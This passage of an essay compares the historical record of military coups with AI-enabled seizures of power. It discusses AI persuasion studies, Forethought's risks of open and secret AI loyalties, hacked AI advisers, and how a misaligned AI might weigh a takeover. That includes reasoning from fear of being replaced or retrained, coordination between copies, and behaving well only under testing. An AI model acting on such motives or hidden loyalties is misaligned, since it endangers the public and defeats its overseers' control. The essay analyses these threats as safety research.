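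Trust may be the hardest of these to acquire, and recent experiments give some idea of how persuasive AI can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the policies and prepared in advance. The AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

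The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Debaters took about a minute and a half per reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI systems began replying in under a second and averaged 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

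These results don't show that an AI could talk an army into a coup. The people in the studies risked little by changing their minds, whereas an officer who joins the losing side may die. He also wants to know what other officers will do, which he can't learn from a long message full of facts about policy.

An AI could hold a separate conversation with every commander at once, which no group of plotters could do. But private conversations don't create a public signal, and if the AI approached the commanders before the coup, any of them could report the plot.

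### Replacing supporters with AI

A human leader who already has authority could use AI to avoid much of this persuasion. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which no system did when they wrote in April 2025. They identify three risk factors:

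- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could insist that military robots obey him because he is the army's commander-in-chief, with no clear rule about what they should do if his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation could pass it on until systems with the same loyalty were running military equipment.
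- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could have far stronger AI than anyone else, and use it to hack, develop weapons or plan.

The first two could remove the need to win over undecided officers. If it takes 60% of a country's usable force to bring down the government, a leader whose loyal robots make up 60% of that force needs nobody else. He doesn't need to capture a radio station or put a respected general on screen, because commanders waiting to see who wins can't change the result.

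Davidson thinks a much smaller share could be enough. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he suggests that 10% of AI systems could carry out a coup if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He is right about that case, but what the other systems do in a crisis matters as much as how many are loyal to the plotters. If the loyal systems held 10% of the force, the plotters would have two thirds of the force in action if systems with another 5% resisted, but only a third if systems with 20% resisted.

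Loyal AI could also help a leader after he takes power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so many people were dissatisfied with how it ran the country. Soldiers who seize ministries still need people to staff them. AI workers might let a ruler do without those people, so a coup that would once have passed the seven-day test and then collapsed could become permanent.

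Forethought also describes a military coup that needs no robots. The plotters hack an AI adviser that the officers have come to rely on, and make it tell them all that the coup already has the army's support. This could work better than a broadcast, because each officer would hear the claim from a source he trusts and know that his colleagues use it too. But if officers knew that plotters could hack the adviser, they would have good reason to distrust it during a coup.

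### Objections to the AI-enabled coup

One objection is that armies would test AI systems thoroughly before giving them weapons. Davidson and his co-authors expect careful testing, but they reply that competition between countries could rush it, and that someone might build in a secret loyalty long before the army buys anything. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking. This last point is most convincing if one company is far ahead, because if several are about equal, auditors can use one company's AI to examine another's. Davidson and his co-authors agree that a single leading project would make the risk much greater.

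Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. But in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to have the law on their side. Davidson and his co-authors add that a leader could use AI to write justifications that persuade military AI systems to help him. Human soldiers can also be unsure whether an order is legal, but thousands of them will interpret it in different ways and some will refuse it, whereas identical AI systems may all reach the same wrong answer.

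Others may doubt that any army will replace most of its soldiers with robots. Davidson and his co-authors reply that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. This is true, but those coups still depended on undecided officers. A few battalions were enough because everyone else stayed in barracks, often because they expected others to do the same. We don't know whether human soldiers would stand aside for a few battalions of robots. They might be less willing to fight machines that can't be reasoned with, or more willing because they wouldn't be killing their comrades.

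A last objection is that someone powerful enough to attempt such a coup could remove any safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a leader might remove many of them, but not all, since a government can't, for example, change a company's terms of service by itself. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Powell's finding that divided armies deter coup attempts gives this some support.

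These replies make the danger plausible, but they don't show how likely it is. Nobody has yet carried out a coup with an army of loyal machines, so such coups have no known success rate.

### How an AI takeover would differ from a coup

An AI might also try to take power for itself. The usual concern is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Whatever restrains ambitious people fails fairly often, and it might fail to restrain such an AI too. Powell and Thyne's list averages about four coup attempts per country per century, two of them successful. If AI packed a century of economic and technological change into a few years, it might also bring a century's worth of coups and civil wars. Humans could then be in a dangerous position, still owning most of the wealth but contributing little to the economy and controlling few weapons.

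This argument is weak where it infers more coups from faster change. Coup attempts have become rarer since the 1960s, while technology has kept changing quickly. The average also obscures enormous differences between countries. Still, the argument is a good reason not to assume that human institutions reliably stop violent seizures of power.

**Capturing a working state.** Coup plotters are usually insiders who take over an army, a treasury and a civil service that already function. The day after a successful coup, most people go back to work. They might not work for an AI, which could then need to run factories and power stations without them. This makes the AI's task harder than a coup, so it needs a better plan. The difference shrinks if AI systems already run much of the economy, or if the AI rules through a human leader whom people accept.

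A coup can succeed while every other government remains in place. An AI that wanted power over humanity would have to deal with all of them, including those with nuclear weapons. If it had to defeat ten governments and had an independent 90% chance against each, it would have only about a 35% chance of defeating them all.

This also makes an adequate plan harder to find, but the AI might not need to defeat governments one at a time. Forethought argues that whoever seized the country leading in AI could end up controlling the rest of the world. The AIs also wouldn't all have to be on the same side. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire even though he had to fight other Spaniards during the conquest.

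Fear of death makes most officers demand reasonable odds before they join a plot. An AI may have less to lose, particularly if it expects its developers to replace or retrain it anyway. Suppose it values success as much as it dislikes being caught, and thinks that staying obedient would be 90% as bad as a failed attempt. It would then be willing to try any plan with more than a 5% chance of success, including plans that most officers would reject as too risky.

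If AIs were willing to act on a low chance of success, attempts would be more common, but most of them would fail. Some of those failures would alert people in time to prevent a more serious attempt. An AI that would lose little by waiting might instead stay obedient until its chances were very good. We can't infer from coup data which is more likely, because both depend on what the AI wants and what it expects to happen to it.

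Human plotters also fear betrayal, and AI copies may have their greatest advantage here. If a thousand people each have an independent 0.1% chance of revealing a plot, it stays secret only 37% of the time. A thousand copies of one AI might all behave alike, in which case a 0.1% chance that the AI would reveal the plot means it stays secret 99.9% of the time.

AI systems from several companies would presumably be less alike, but they might still act as only a few parties, and a few parties can often make a deal. One of them might prefer to make a deal with humans instead. People would then have to recognise an honest warning, perhaps while several AI systems were accusing one another, and reward the system that had told the truth.

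Similarity between copies of an AI can also help defenders. Developers can put a copy through as many simulated plots as they like to see whether it joins, which nobody can do with a military officer. What they learn from one copy should apply to the others. This works less well if the AI can tell a test from the real thing and behaves well only when tested.

There is already some evidence that programs can learn to cooperate without being told to. In simulated markets, pricing algorithms have learned to collude to keep prices high. This is far from seizing power, since the algorithms didn't have to govern anyone or hold on to their gains against people trying to stop them.

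**AI on the defenders' side.** A government could use AI to detect plots, secure its computers and check the information its officers receive. A plan to seize power would then have to be better, because it would face human defenders with AI help. If both sides had equally good AI, the side that began in the stronger position, usually the government, would probably gain most. That would make ordinary coups by officers harder. But a president trying to escape the limits on his own power also begins in a strong position, so AI could make self-coups easier.

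Defenders also need to trust their AI, which they couldn't do if it shared the plotters' hidden loyalties or had become too capable for people to judge its work. Its developers could train it to report conspiracies, but people would still have to decide whether a report was true, possibly without any evidence they could understand. Davidson and his co-authors recommend buying military AI from several independent providers and giving strong AI to many different groups, so that no single failure leaves everyone defenseless. Independent providers may still not be enough for AI more capable than any human, if they can all make the same kinds of mistake.

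### Which AI scenarios coup data can inform

Coup data are most useful for plots in which people still have to persuade other people.

| Scenario | Whose choices could decide it | What coup data can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Officers use AI to help with an ordinary coup | Undecided officers | Position, signalling and the effect of guards |
| A president uses AI to escape limits on his power | Judges, legislators, police and soldiers | Some of the same, though past self-coups are a closer comparison |
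| A leader uses a largely automated army | Whoever controls the remaining forces | The value of position, but little about signalling |
| A misaligned AI takes power for itself | Possibly nobody outside the AI systems involved | Very little |

An officer with an AI adviser would still need troops, and his colleagues would still try to guess who was going to win. AI might help him write a better announcement, choose a better time or realise that his plan was hopeless. Because of the selection effect, such help could mainly increase the number of coup attempts, with little change in the success rate.

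The ordinary coup rate is a poor guide for a president who wants to escape elections and courts, because Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but less so against leaders who remove checks on their power one at a time. His example is Venezuela, where officers repeatedly failed to seize power but an elected government gradually became authoritarian. A country's record of defeating officers may therefore be weak evidence that it is safe from its own president, with or without AI.

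Past coups would be a weaker guide to what would happen with a largely automated army. They would still suggest that controlling the force nearest the leader is a great advantage. But most of what we know about broadcasts, rumours and hesitating commanders comes from armies whose soldiers could refuse to fight. If the machines can't refuse, that evidence applies only to the people who remain in the army.

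The record of past coups is least useful for understanding takeover by a misaligned AI. Humans led every attempt on Powell and Thyne's list, usually against one government, and most of them wanted to rule a country that would go on working much as before. We don't know what chance of success an AI would demand, how many attempts it could make, or whether it would need human support at all, so the coup success rate of about one half isn't even a rough estimate of its chances.

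Coups show that it would be unwise to rely on an AI's inability to compute a perfect plan. If the AI worked through a human general, we could also learn something from coups about his chances of taking power, but not about whether he would keep following the AI's advice once he was president.
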